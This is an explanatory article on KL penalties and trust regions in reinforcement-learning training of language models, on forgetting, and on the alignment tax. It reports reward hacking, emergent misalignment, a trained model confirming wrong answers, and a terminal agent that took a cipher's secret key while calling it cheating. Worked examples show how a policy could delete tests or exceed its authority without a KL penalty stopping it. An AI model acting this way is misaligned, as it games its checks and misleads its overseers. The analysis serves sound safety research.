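Because a model can learn more by forgetting more, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could achieve. Scores on the old tasks stayed almost constant as the new skill improved with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tasks.

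Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and final models on prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. They used $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained model. This is the reverse of the direction used in a KL penalty, and it becomes large when the trained model hardly ever gives answers that the starting model gave often.

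Lambert quotes an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that a fitted curve accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. That figure comes from a toy experiment in which a small network first learned to classify pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits alone. In the second stage, the network only had to answer with a digit of the right parity, so it could label a picture of a 4 as 0 or 8. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothes. With language models the $R^2$ was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy measurements.

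Among the other predictors tried in the toy experiment, the KL divergence taken in the direction a KL penalty uses did nearly as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and total variation distance reached 0.80. Measures of how far the network's weights or internal activations had moved reached at most 0.58. Two networks whose parameters have moved equally far can therefore have forgotten very different amounts.

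### Why reinforcement learning drifts less

The digit task also shows how training can keep a network near its starting policy without a penalty. Suppose the starting network, given a picture of a 4, assigns each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16, or 0.8 in total. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. If it raises all five in proportion, each ends at 0.2, and the network is always right at a divergence of $\ln(1/0.8)\approx0.22$ nats from the start. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that label every even digit "0" also makes the network always right, but it moves all the probability to one answer, at a divergence of $\ln(1/0.16)\approx1.83$ nats.

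In general, let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $q$ any policy that gives only correct ones. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\frac{1}{\pi_0(S)}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,S)\big),$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,S)$ is the starting policy restricted to its correct answers and rescaled. Every perfect policy has to pay the first term. The second is zero only for the rescaled policy, which is therefore the closest perfect policy to the start. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the closest perfect policy that the model can represent, provided the set of representable policies has a certain convenient shape. Neural networks generally don't satisfy that condition, so the theorem explains a tendency and guarantees nothing about a real model.

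To find which feature of reinforcement learning matters, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model as it trained, and two used answers written in advance. Within each pair, one method learned from both right and wrong answers, and the other only from right ones. Models trained with either on-policy method forgot and drifted little. Learning from wrong answers made no clear difference.

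Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning for comparable gains. They trained each of four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then measured how much performance fell on the other tasks, on mathematics problems and on two tests of safe behavior.

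They also tested the KL penalty by running the same algorithm with $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=0$. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar, except when the Llama models were trained to follow instructions. In most of these experiments, the penalty added little to the protection that on-policy data already gave.

Their result contradicts the common expectation that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty forgets more than supervised fine-tuning. That expectation comes from the objectives. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the KL divergence of the target distribution from the policy, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to anything the target contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which lets a policy concentrate on a few good answers. Chen and colleagues simulated both objectives with bell curves, one for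 old knowledge and one for the new task. For the same gain on the new task, a policy with a single peak did lose more of its overlap with the old curve under the reinforcement-learning objective (0.70, against 0.64 under the supervised one). When the policy had two peaks, the reinforcement-learning objective moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place, while under the supervised objective the policy lost 0.12 of the old overlap. Language models are probably more like the policy with two peaks, because they can do many different things.

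### Whether low drift is the cause

Drift and forgetting could be strongly correlated even if drift doesn't cause forgetting. On-policy training might limit both, for instance by adjusting only answers that the model already gives. In that case low drift would be a side effect of the training method, and reducing drift by other means might not reduce forgetting.

The best evidence that drift causes forgetting comes from the digit task, where Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels required the least drift. A network trained on these labels by ordinary supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. So the reinforcement learning algorithm itself didn't protect the old skill. But the network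 already assigned high probability to the low-drift labels, so the experiment changed more than the drift. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why drift on a new task should disrupt old knowledge, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

One of Chen and colleagues' results fits this account poorly. They used supervised fine-tuning to train each starting model on its own correct answers to the training questions. By the equation above, those answers are samples from the closest perfect policy, so training on them should cause little forgetting, but it caused considerably more than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain. Perhaps the models fitted the particular answers in a finite sample and drifted further than the equation implies. A learning rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the task less well, even with more passes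 over the data. Sampling new answers from the current model at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially.

InstructGPT provides another reason for caution. Its KL penalty acted directly on drift over the training prompts, the quantity that predicts forgetting in *RL's Razor* apart from its direction, and a hundredfold increase didn't restore the lost skills. A measure can predict damage across ordinary training runs and still be a poor thing to control. (The imitation stage had already changed the model before the penalty applied, which may also have mattered.)

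Supervised training also damages the general skills of larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but all three lost a substantial part of those skills in reaching high accuracy in chemistry.

### Protecting chosen behavior

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's safe behavior. Researchers had found that fine-tuning a model only on insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Selective Generalization*, a 2025 project by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways of using a small set of examples of good behavior to prevent such spillover. The set was less than a quarter the size of the training data.

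The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give harmful medical advice. They wanted it to learn this behavior without becoming harmful elsewhere. The harmful advice stood in for any behavior that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 80 as misaligned. They could use about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

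Adding these examples to the training data didn't help and made the model slightly worse on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The best trade-offs came from DPO and from a KL penalty computed on the examples of good behavior. This penalty, unlike the one in RLHF, compares the trained and original models on the behavior that the researchers want to keep, which left the model freer to change its medical answers. InstructGPT used pretraining text for a similar purpose.

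The second test used a 2-billion-parameter model and questions about greatest common divisors. Some questions included a proposed answer, always correct, for the model to confirm. The model got better at arithmetic, including a related operation that the data never mentioned, but it also began to confirm wrong answers when it knew the right ones. To counter this, Azarbal and colleagues used examples in which an assistant corrected users about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, but it did worse than a method that removes the part of each update that would affect the capital-city examples. With six runs per method, the uncertainty was large.

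Their summary says that the simple KL penalty outperformed more sophisticated methods, which is more favorable than the two tests together support. In both tests, keeping more of the old behavior still meant giving up some of the new skill, whichever method was used. Longer training with the penalty improved this trade-off in the medical test but did not remove it.

The protection also depended on the subject of the examples. Only examples about common divisors stopped the model from confirming wrong answers on that subject, while corrections about capital cities did not. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colors to points based on an accompanying word, then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell from 100% to zero. When they added examples for a single word from another category, such as a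 food, the model relearned that word but still got most other foods wrong.

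## Published recipes for training reasoning models and agents

If a KL penalty does little to preserve skills that the training prompts don't cover, the main reason left to use one is that engineers don't trust the reward. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, mostly train on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems with an answer key or code with tests. With these verifiable rewards, many developers have stopped using a KL penalty toward a reference policy, though most of them still limit how far the policy may move from the sampling policy.

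### GRPO and its two constraints

Engineers usually train these models with GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024 and used for its reasoning model R1. PPO normally needs a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each problem and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

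where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $s$ the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and all the tokens in an answer share its advantage. A group in which every answer is right, or every answer wrong, gives the policy no direction to move in.

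Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETR*, write GRPO's objective for a single token as

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability under the sampling policy. The first part is PPO's clipping, and the second is the KL penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of $\beta$ with verifiable rewards.

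In RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can score reliably. An answer key can be used to check a sum reliably however strangely the model worded its reasoning, so Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. The penalty also takes memory and computing time, since the reference model has to be run on every sampled answer.

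### Who dropped the penalty and who kept it

Two recipes from 2025, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, dropped the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that their developers argued it is needlessly conservative for long chains of thought. An example shows why it might be. Suppose a model learns to check its work, and this makes it diverge from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the divergence is 50 nats. At $\beta=0.04$, the penalty is 2 units of reward, while the reward for a right answer is only 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero, also from 2025, trained without the penalty too.

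Developers of much larger models also trained without a KL penalty in 2026. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. The GLM-5 team's stated reason is speed, so we can't infer from it whether a slower run with the penalty would have reached the same quality.

A policy trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily drift indefinitely. Lambert shows the public log of a GRPO run with $\beta$ set to zero on OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Shenfeld and colleagues had also found that training on a model's own answers causes relatively little drift. Engineers still watch the divergence, because a very large value usually means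 a bug or a broken model.

Other developers kept the penalty. ProRL, another 2025 recipe, periodically resets the reference policy to the current policy, which changes what the penalty does. Suppose every round of training continues until the policy is the best one under the penalty. The first round multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by the same factor again. After $k$ rounds,

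$$\pi_k\propto\pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta},$$

which is the policy that a single penalty of $\beta/k$ would have produced. In the two-answer example with $\beta\approx0.455$, the probability of the better answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, then to 0.988 and then to 0.999. With resets, the penalty restrains each round but leaves the destination open, so it works more like a trust region than like a leash.

### TMax

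For most of these recipes, nobody has published a comparison of the same training with and without the penalty. An exception is the recipe in *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) for training open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. The 9-billion-parameter model went from solving 20.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a demanding test of such agents, to 29.6%. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe omits the penalty ($\beta=0$).

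Ivison and colleagues found several ways to make collapses less severe, so engineers don't have to give up reward to do it. Their runs had often collapsed after about 300 updates. They made training more stable by computing the network's last layer at higher precision and by sampling 32 attempts at each task instead of 8. They also improved the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the agent's commands run. To their surprise, reducing noise from the sandboxes could be enough for a run to train smoothly to 1,000 updates instead of collapsing at 300. They tested each run every 100 updates and reported the version that did best on an easier benchmark, so a late collapse did little harm to the published scores.

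The lower reward is harder to interpret because the programs that awarded it were unreliable. Ivison and colleagues had another language model examine their 14,601 original tasks. It classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to ensure that the agent had finished the job, and another 10.9% as leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. It found only 7.7% to be free of faults. Even a verifiable reward can therefore be a proxy. If the KL ablation used tasks in this condition, the penalty may have lowered the reward partly by reducing shortcuts.

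The researchers used the same language model to fix the tasks by rewriting the weak checks and removing leaked answers, and they dropped the tasks it couldn't fix. Training on the repaired tasks raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the easier benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 27.3% to 29.6%, a difference no larger than the uncertainty.

The finished agent still cheated occasionally. In one test it was supposed to break a cipher by analysing its output, but it imported the secret key from the cipher's code. In its reasoning, the agent called this cheating and noted that the instructions didn't forbid it. It then submitted the result and received no credit.

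Training without a KL penalty didn't visibly damage the skills that Ivison and colleagues measured. The agent got better at fixing bugs in real software, and its score on competition mathematics with a terminal available rose from 72% to 93%. Skilled use of a terminal helps on both tests, so they provide little evidence about abilities unrelated to the training.

### Drift from the sampling policy

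TMax dropped the KL penalty but kept a trust region. Lambert explains this by noting that engineers now train agents on tasks that may take more than 20 turns, and the policy may change before an agent finishes one. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and became more unstable past 10.

A further difficulty is training–inference mismatch. One program, the inference engine, runs the model to produce answers, and another computes the updates. Even with identical parameters, the two programs give slightly different probabilities because of rounding and differences in their code. The data therefore come from a policy that differs somewhat from the one being trained, even before the first update. The differences can add up over a long answer. If the two programs' probabilities differed by 0.1% on every token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer would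 differ by a factor of about 22,000.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the trust-region theorems to this setting. The bound behind TRPO discounts later rewards, but language-model training usually doesn't, and without discounting that bound becomes infinitely loose. Their version uses the maximum length of an answer, $T$ tokens, instead. Let $J$ be the expected reward, $\mu$ the sampling policy, $L$ the gain predicted by the surrogate and $\xi$ the largest possible reward. Then

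$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\;\ge\;L-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token.

The predicted gain $L$ can't exceed $2\xi TD_{\max}$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D_{\max}$ is below $1/(T-1)$. In the largest experiments, answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so the limit is about 0.00006. The trust region used in most of these experiments allowed shifts of 0.2, over 3,000 times that limit.

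They also proved a second bound, which subtracts $4\xi\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the distances over all the tokens in an answer. This is far less than the first bound subtracts when the policies differ at only a few tokens. If an answer has 1,000 tokens, the policies differ by 0.01 at ten of them, and the largest reward is 1, the second bound subtracts 0.4 and the first about 200. But $L$ is at most $2\xi\bar D$, half of what the second bound subtracts, so this bound can limit the possible loss but never guarantee an improvement. The case for the trust regions that engineers actually use again depends on experiments.

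### Why a ratio is a poor measure of drift

Qi and colleagues' main criticism is of the clipping that GRPO inherited from PPO. At each position in an answer, the total variation distance between the policies is half of $|\rho-1|$ averaged over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. Clipping uses only the ratio $\rho$ for the token that was sampled, which is a noisy estimate of this distance when most tokens in the vocabulary are very improbable, as two of their examples show.

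| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the sampling policy | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability after the update | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence (this token against all others) | 0.009 nats | 0.181 nats |

With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping blocks any further increase in the rare token's probability, even though the policy has barely changed. It doesn't block the update to the common token, where almost a fifth of the probability has moved to other tokens.

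DPPO masks some tokens, which removes them from the update. It masks a token when the divergence between the trained policy and the sampling policy at that token exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and the update would push the token's probability further from its value under the sampling policy. Updates that bring the two policies closer together are always kept, even when the divergence exceeds $\delta$.

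Computing the full divergence would require storing a probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position. DPPO therefore treats the choice as one between the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance then becomes

$$\big|\mu(a)-\pi(a)\big|$$

for the sampled token $a$. This can miss changes. If two other tokens trade places and the sampled one stays as likely as before, the estimate is zero. In practice, a version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens did about equally well.

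In the table's second example, a limit of 0.15 on the total variation distance blocks the common token, as does a limit of 0.05 nats on the KL divergence. The shift of 0.19 still passes under a total variation limit of 0.2, the setting in most of Qi and colleagues' large experiments. TMax uses a stricter limit of 0.1.

### Training with and without a trust region

Qi and colleagues tested whether the very low learning rates used to train language models, often around one millionth, make a trust region unnecessary. They used 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was known to be able to solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually get all of them right. They deliberately used a low-precision number format to expose numerical issues.

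With two methods that had no trust region, the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities kept growing, and then performance collapsed. With DPPO, the mismatch stayed small and the final reward was almost perfect.

The point from which the trust region measures drift was just as important. Many open-source systems have the training program recompute the probabilities of the sampled answers and then limit drift from those values, which does not account for the mismatch. A method that worked this way also collapsed, and so did DPPO when the researchers changed only this part of it. Measuring drift from the original sampling probabilities also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter, because it avoids the recomputation.

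Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They started from an unrestricted method and blocked only updates from wrong answers on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This kept training stable. A limit of 0.8 did not, and neither did a limit of 0.5 measured from recomputed probabilities. The harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. The researchers suspect that penalizing a token to which the model had given a very high probability can corrupt the model's knowledge.

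These experiments are some of the clearest evidence that constraining optimization can raise the score on the objective being optimized. The trust region helped because the data were a poor guide to larger changes, not because it altered the reward or protected the model from a flawed one. It could help by blocking only a tiny share of updates. Other researchers are trying to remove the mismatch with higher numerical precision or better-matched programs. If they succeed, part of this benefit should disappear.

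Probably not all of it would. Qi and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, that sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. The training and sampling programs can choose different subnetworks for the same token. Router replay makes the training program repeat the choices made during sampling. DPPO without replay did better than the other methods with it, and adding replay improved DPPO further.

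A looser constraint was sometimes better. When Qi and colleagues switched off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a smaller model learned considerably faster. Clipping had often blocked updates to tokens that matter for reasoning, such as "Wait", "Thus", numbers and mathematical symbols. Removing both the upper and lower limits on the low-probability tokens' ratios worked best. Removing only the lower limit made learning fast at first, but the model's answers then lost their variety and its performance dropped.

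Zhang and colleagues also object to a fixed clipping range, but they change its width instead of its measure. Their range depends on the advantage $A$ and on the share $p$ of answers in the group that were right:

$$\epsilon=0.2+0.1\tanh(A)+0.1\cdot4p(1-p).$$

If half the answers in a group are right, the limit is 0.38 for a right answer and 0.22 for a wrong one. An update can therefore move further toward a right answer than away from a wrong one, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding about where the damage comes from. On four mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.5% with this rule and 47.1% with ordinary GRPO. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 instead gave 48.7%.

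The large developers have their own versions. According to Lambert, GLM-5 uses a mask called IcePop, and the Kimi recipes mask tokens whose log-ratio falls outside an interval. This log-ratio is 4.6 for the rare token in the table and −0.21 for the common one, so by Qi and colleagues' argument, Kimi's rule should still be too strict with rare tokens. Developers agree more on limiting drift from the sampling policy than on how to measure it.

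None of these masks protects against a flawed reward. Qi and colleagues also used DPPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. The reward rose from 51 after 150 updates to 70 after 450, but the later versions did worse than the one at 150 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside comparison of answers. The researchers recognized this as reward hacking and reported the version at 150 instead. DPPO improved the model faster than GRPO, and with this early stopping its answers won 80.9% of comparisons after correction for length, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% for the starting model.

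### Many policies with a perfect score

A reward of 0 or 1 doesn't specify how often a policy should give each correct answer. In an example from Dymetman, a model can give five answers, of which the first three are correct. The starting model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A policy that always gives the first answer gets the same perfect score as one that alternates among the three correct answers.

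A KL penalty breaks the tie. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and then rescales all five probabilities to sum to 1, so the correct answers keep their relative proportions. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the policy approaches probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for the three correct answers and zero for the other two. This limit is the starting model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

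Shenfeld and colleagues had proved that, under favourable conditions, reinforcement learning reaches this same closest perfect policy without any penalty. Their result concerns the route that training takes and Dymetman's concerns the objective, so the two are compatible. If training followed that route exactly, the penalty would select a policy that training would reach without it.

In theory, the penalty barely reduces accuracy. At $\beta=0.04$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 72 billion, so if the starting model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the best policy under the penalty fails about once in 72 million. The penalty may still be too conservative in practice, because the formula assumes that the policy can pick out correct answers without changing anything else about them. A real network has to learn a method for finding them, which may require far more divergence, as with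 the model that learns to check its work.

Dymetman argues that, because of the same limitation, a weak penalty can favor a less varied policy. Suppose a network can't represent the filtered model exactly and must choose between two policies. One is correct 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers in the original proportions. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer in 88% of cases. Their divergences from the starting model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the varied policy has the higher penalized reward, 0.886 against 0.858. With $\beta=0.04$, the repetitive policy has the higher reward, 0.931 against 0.912. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.064, the repetitive policy's five-point gain in accuracy outweighs its larger penalty.

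Loss of variety is a known problem in this kind of training. A model may become more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, sometimes even less likely than the model it started from. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a set of mathematics problems, GRPO raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9% to 7.3% but lowered its best-of-32 score from 40.3% to 33.6%. With their adjustable clipping range, average accuracy was 20.3% and the best-of-32 score was 60.4%, so the trust region also affects variety.

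Dymetman suggests aiming at the filtered model directly, using the opposite direction of divergence from the one in a KL penalty. This divergence is finite and rewards a policy for covering all the correct answers. The divergence in a KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer even a tiny probability, as every ordinary language model does. Dymetman illustrates the collapse only with small examples, which show that it can happen but not how much of the lost variety in real models it explains.

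### Why recipes are weak evidence

A published recipe describes a combination of choices that worked, and it rarely isolates the effect of any one. DAPO dropped the KL penalty, but it also raised the upper clipping limit and changed how tokens count toward the loss. Its success shows that a model can train well without the penalty, but not that dropping the penalty helped. TMax tested the penalty separately, but its sandboxes were so unreliable that they could determine whether a run collapsed, so even a separate test can be misleading.

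Developers also have little reason to publish failed runs. If ten teams dropped the KL penalty and six of their runs failed, readers might see only the four successful recipes. The same selective publication could have made the penalty look better than it was in the years when everyone used it.

The recipes are also not independent. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained on DAPO's mathematics problems with the same training software, mostly using Qwen models. TMax uses DPPO's mask and also starts from Qwen models. A peculiarity of those models or that software could make the same choice look good in all three.

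Experiments that change one thing at a time would be more informative, but they are expensive with large models. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* reports 910 runs across thirteen settings and measures how many successful groups of attempts a run needed. Two of the settings used a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, which is 25 times the common value. One of those two also divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, and its runs needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither change. However, the models were tiny, with as few as 1.3 million parameters, and the fitted results already failed to predict results at model sizes left out of the fit.

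## What the cases show about control and capability

The argument from these cases to AI control runs as follows:

1. Regularization, KL penalties and trust regions restrict what an optimizer may do.
2. Models trained under these restrictions often do better than models trained without them.
3. Controlling an AI system means restricting what it may do.
4. Therefore control need not make a system less capable, and may make it more capable.

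Ridge regression on noisy data is a proven counterexample to the claim that every restriction reduces performance. But few people who worry about the alignment tax believe that claim. They worry about particular restrictions, such as a rule that an agent must not exceed its instructions. The cases are evidence about such a rule only if the rule helps for the same reasons that weight decay or a trust region does.

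The word "restrict" is also used in two different senses. Control usually means forbidding a finished system to do particular things, which neither weight decay nor a trust region does.

### Capability is not one dial

Defenders of constraints point out that capability has many parts, and that a constraint can remove one part without affecting the others. This is a better argument than the analogy with weight decay. Customers often pay for the constraint itself. For example, a model trained only to predict text may answer a question with five more questions, because web pages contain lists of questions. RLHF makes most possible continuations very unlikely, and those that remain are useful far more often.

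A constraint can also be acceptable without improving performance if it removes only abilities that nobody uses. Many stories of AI catastrophe involve a system that accepts any harm today for an enormous payoff in the remote future. A haulage company would lose nothing if its planning agent ignored everything beyond the next ten years.

This works less well for abilities that are both valuable and dangerous. Skill at finding flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, and an agent's ability to work around obstacles makes it both more useful and harder to contain. Most of the dispute is about abilities like these.

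*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and proposes that some techniques shift the whole trade-off curve, making a model both safer and more capable. Its writers surveyed over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The writers acknowledge that a developer using these techniques may still have to choose between a little more safety and a little more performance.

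Their main example is RLHF, which teaches a model both to be helpful and what to refuse. One commenter objected to comparing the resulting model with the model before RLHF. The commenter expected that if raters had rewarded only helpfulness, the model would have been at least as capable, so the effect of refusals on capability should be measured against that helpful-only model. The writers replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its base version, which goes far beyond refusals. That is a fair defense of RLHF as a technique, but it also suggests that most of the gain came from training that a company with no interest in safety would have done anyway.

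Another commenter distinguished several meanings of "alignment tax." Alignment work may make today's AI products more useful on average, but a safe transformative AI (one powerful enough to change society profoundly) may still be much harder to build than a dangerous one. The experiments with KL penalties and trust regions measured only usefulness.

A harsher objection was that RLHF makes matters worse by training models to avoid actions that people can recognize as bad, which conceals the failures researchers need to see. The writers answered that without such training, today's models would explain to anyone who asked how to build bombs or make anthrax. Each side has a point, because the objection concerns the prospects of controlling later models and the reply concerns how present ones behave. KL penalties can also conceal failures. When Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed their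 reward, the model produced obscene text, and the penalty kept it fluent.

### Staying near a known model

Some writers on alignment see a safety property in the way reinforcement learning has developed. The classic fear is that an optimizer will find a horrible solution that scores well and that nobody imagined. Modern methods start from a model that imitates people, shift probability gradually from worse actions to better ones, and measure each step by how much it changes the model's behavior. On this view, a model that has learned to make failing software tests pass by repairing the code shouldn't suddenly start deleting the tests, unless deleting them has already worked in training. If this is right, research on capabilities has produced some safety as a side effect.

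The usual reply is that a KL penalty shapes a model's sentences but has little effect on its long-term plans. A model can write well-formed paragraphs that lead naturally to the conclusion that it should cheat.

A KL penalty can be too small to deter a bad plan that the reference model already chooses occasionally. Suppose the reference model decides to delete the tests in one attempt out of 1,000. A policy that always makes this decision, and otherwise writes as the reference model would after making it, has a divergence of $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats. At $\beta=0.04$ the penalty is 0.28, so deletion improves the penalized objective if it raises the chance of receiving a reward of 1 by more than 28 percentage points. The divergence averages only 0.0007 nats per token over an answer of 10,000 tokens, and the wording would look normal. A harmless change of style that adds 0.05 nats to every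 token would add 500 nats over the same answer, for a penalty of 20.

A KL penalty can still exclude plans that the reference model would almost never carry out. A plan with a probability of $10^{-30}$ under the reference model adds 69 nats of divergence, for a penalty of 2.8, which is more than the whole reward for success. But models trained on a large part of the internet have learned about many forms of cheating, so many kinds of misconduct are probably far more likely than that.

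Similar actions also don't guarantee similar results, as Laidlaw and colleagues showed with a simulated insulin pump. A useful safety property would limit changes in outcomes.

### The best setting and the safe setting

The opposing view is that trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable under any training method. Developers still have to decide how long to test a system before release, which of its plans a person must approve, how much money and internet access it gets, and how strictly it follows laws and customs. For example, a system that acts without waiting for approval gets more done, but more of what it does may be harmful.

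People who hold this view can accept that constraints sometimes help. Some testing improves a product because developers learn how it fails. Beyond a certain amount, further testing delays the product more than it improves it, and anyone who wants the extra safety has to accept the delay.

The training experiments show the same rise and fall, as with InstructGPT's KL penalty. A developer who tunes for performance will stop at the peak, which may not be safe enough. In the medical example with three possible answers, even with the penalty that gave the highest true reward, the fabricated answer was about five times as common as under the reference policy.

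An invented example shows where the trade-off between control and capability returns. An agent takes 1,000 actions a day for a company, each worth 1. Twenty each have a 10% chance of exceeding the agent's authority, 180 each have a 1% chance, and the rest are harmless. The agent can first ask a person, who always prevents the problem, but each request loses 0.1 through delay. An unauthorized action does 5 units of harm to the company, or 100 when harm to other people is included.

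| The agent asks about | Unauthorized actions per day | Value to the company | Value counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 981 | 620 |
| The 20 riskiest actions | 1.8 | 989 | 818 |
| The 200 risky actions | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Every action | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The company does best if the agent asks about 20 actions, so here a constraint improves performance. That amount of asking still leaves almost two unauthorized actions a day. Preventing them reduces the day's value to the company by 9, or about 1%.

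The safe agent is worth only 1 less to the company than an agent that never asks. Advocates of a negative alignment tax usually make this comparison, between a constrained system and an unconstrained one. But a competitor that has tuned its agent will also have found the setting worth 989, so the safe agent has to compete with that setting.

Tightening a constraint past the setting that gives the best performance may do only modest harm. A smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from it. If tightening the constraint by a tenth beyond its best setting lowers performance by 0.1%, tightening it by half will lower it by about 2.5%. A small safety margin therefore sacrifices very little performance, but a large one can sacrifice a noticeable amount. The safe setting has to be found by experiment, and experiments designed only to find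 the best performance don't reveal it. *Selective Generalization* measured both the new skill and the model's existing good behavior, and found that keeping more of the good behavior still meant giving up some of the skill.

Whether developers would accept such a tax depends partly on competition. Some expect them to, arguing that a few large companies dominate the market and can tolerate some inefficiency, and that governments can require the rest to follow. Skeptics reply that developers will comply with a 0.1% tax much more readily than an 80% one, whatever the law says. Enforcement also requires that outsiders can check the setting. An auditor can read a log of an agent's requests for approval, but would struggle to tell from a finished model's answers what $\beta$ its developer used. Redwood Research also cautions that developers don't necessarily choose safety measures by weighing the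 safety gained against the tax.

### Whether a small step is control

Trust regions are the clearest case of a constraint that raises the score on the objective being optimized. They also provide the least control over the final result, because they limit only the size of each step, and many small steps can still lead anywhere.

A limit on step size could help control a model if someone inspected the model between steps and could undo them. Engineers do save and test intermediate versions, but they make many updates between tests, and a hundred updates could add up to a complete change of behavior. The tests would also have to check for misconduct, but in most published recipes they measure progress on benchmarks.

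Small steps don't filter out bad strategies either. Suppose a policy tries to cheat in one of every 1,000 answers, and training batches are large enough to include some of these attempts. PPO's usual clipping removes the incentive to raise a probability further once it has risen by 20% in one update. If cheating earns more reward and its probability rises by 20% per update, it exceeds one half after 35 updates, and many runs last for hundreds of updates.

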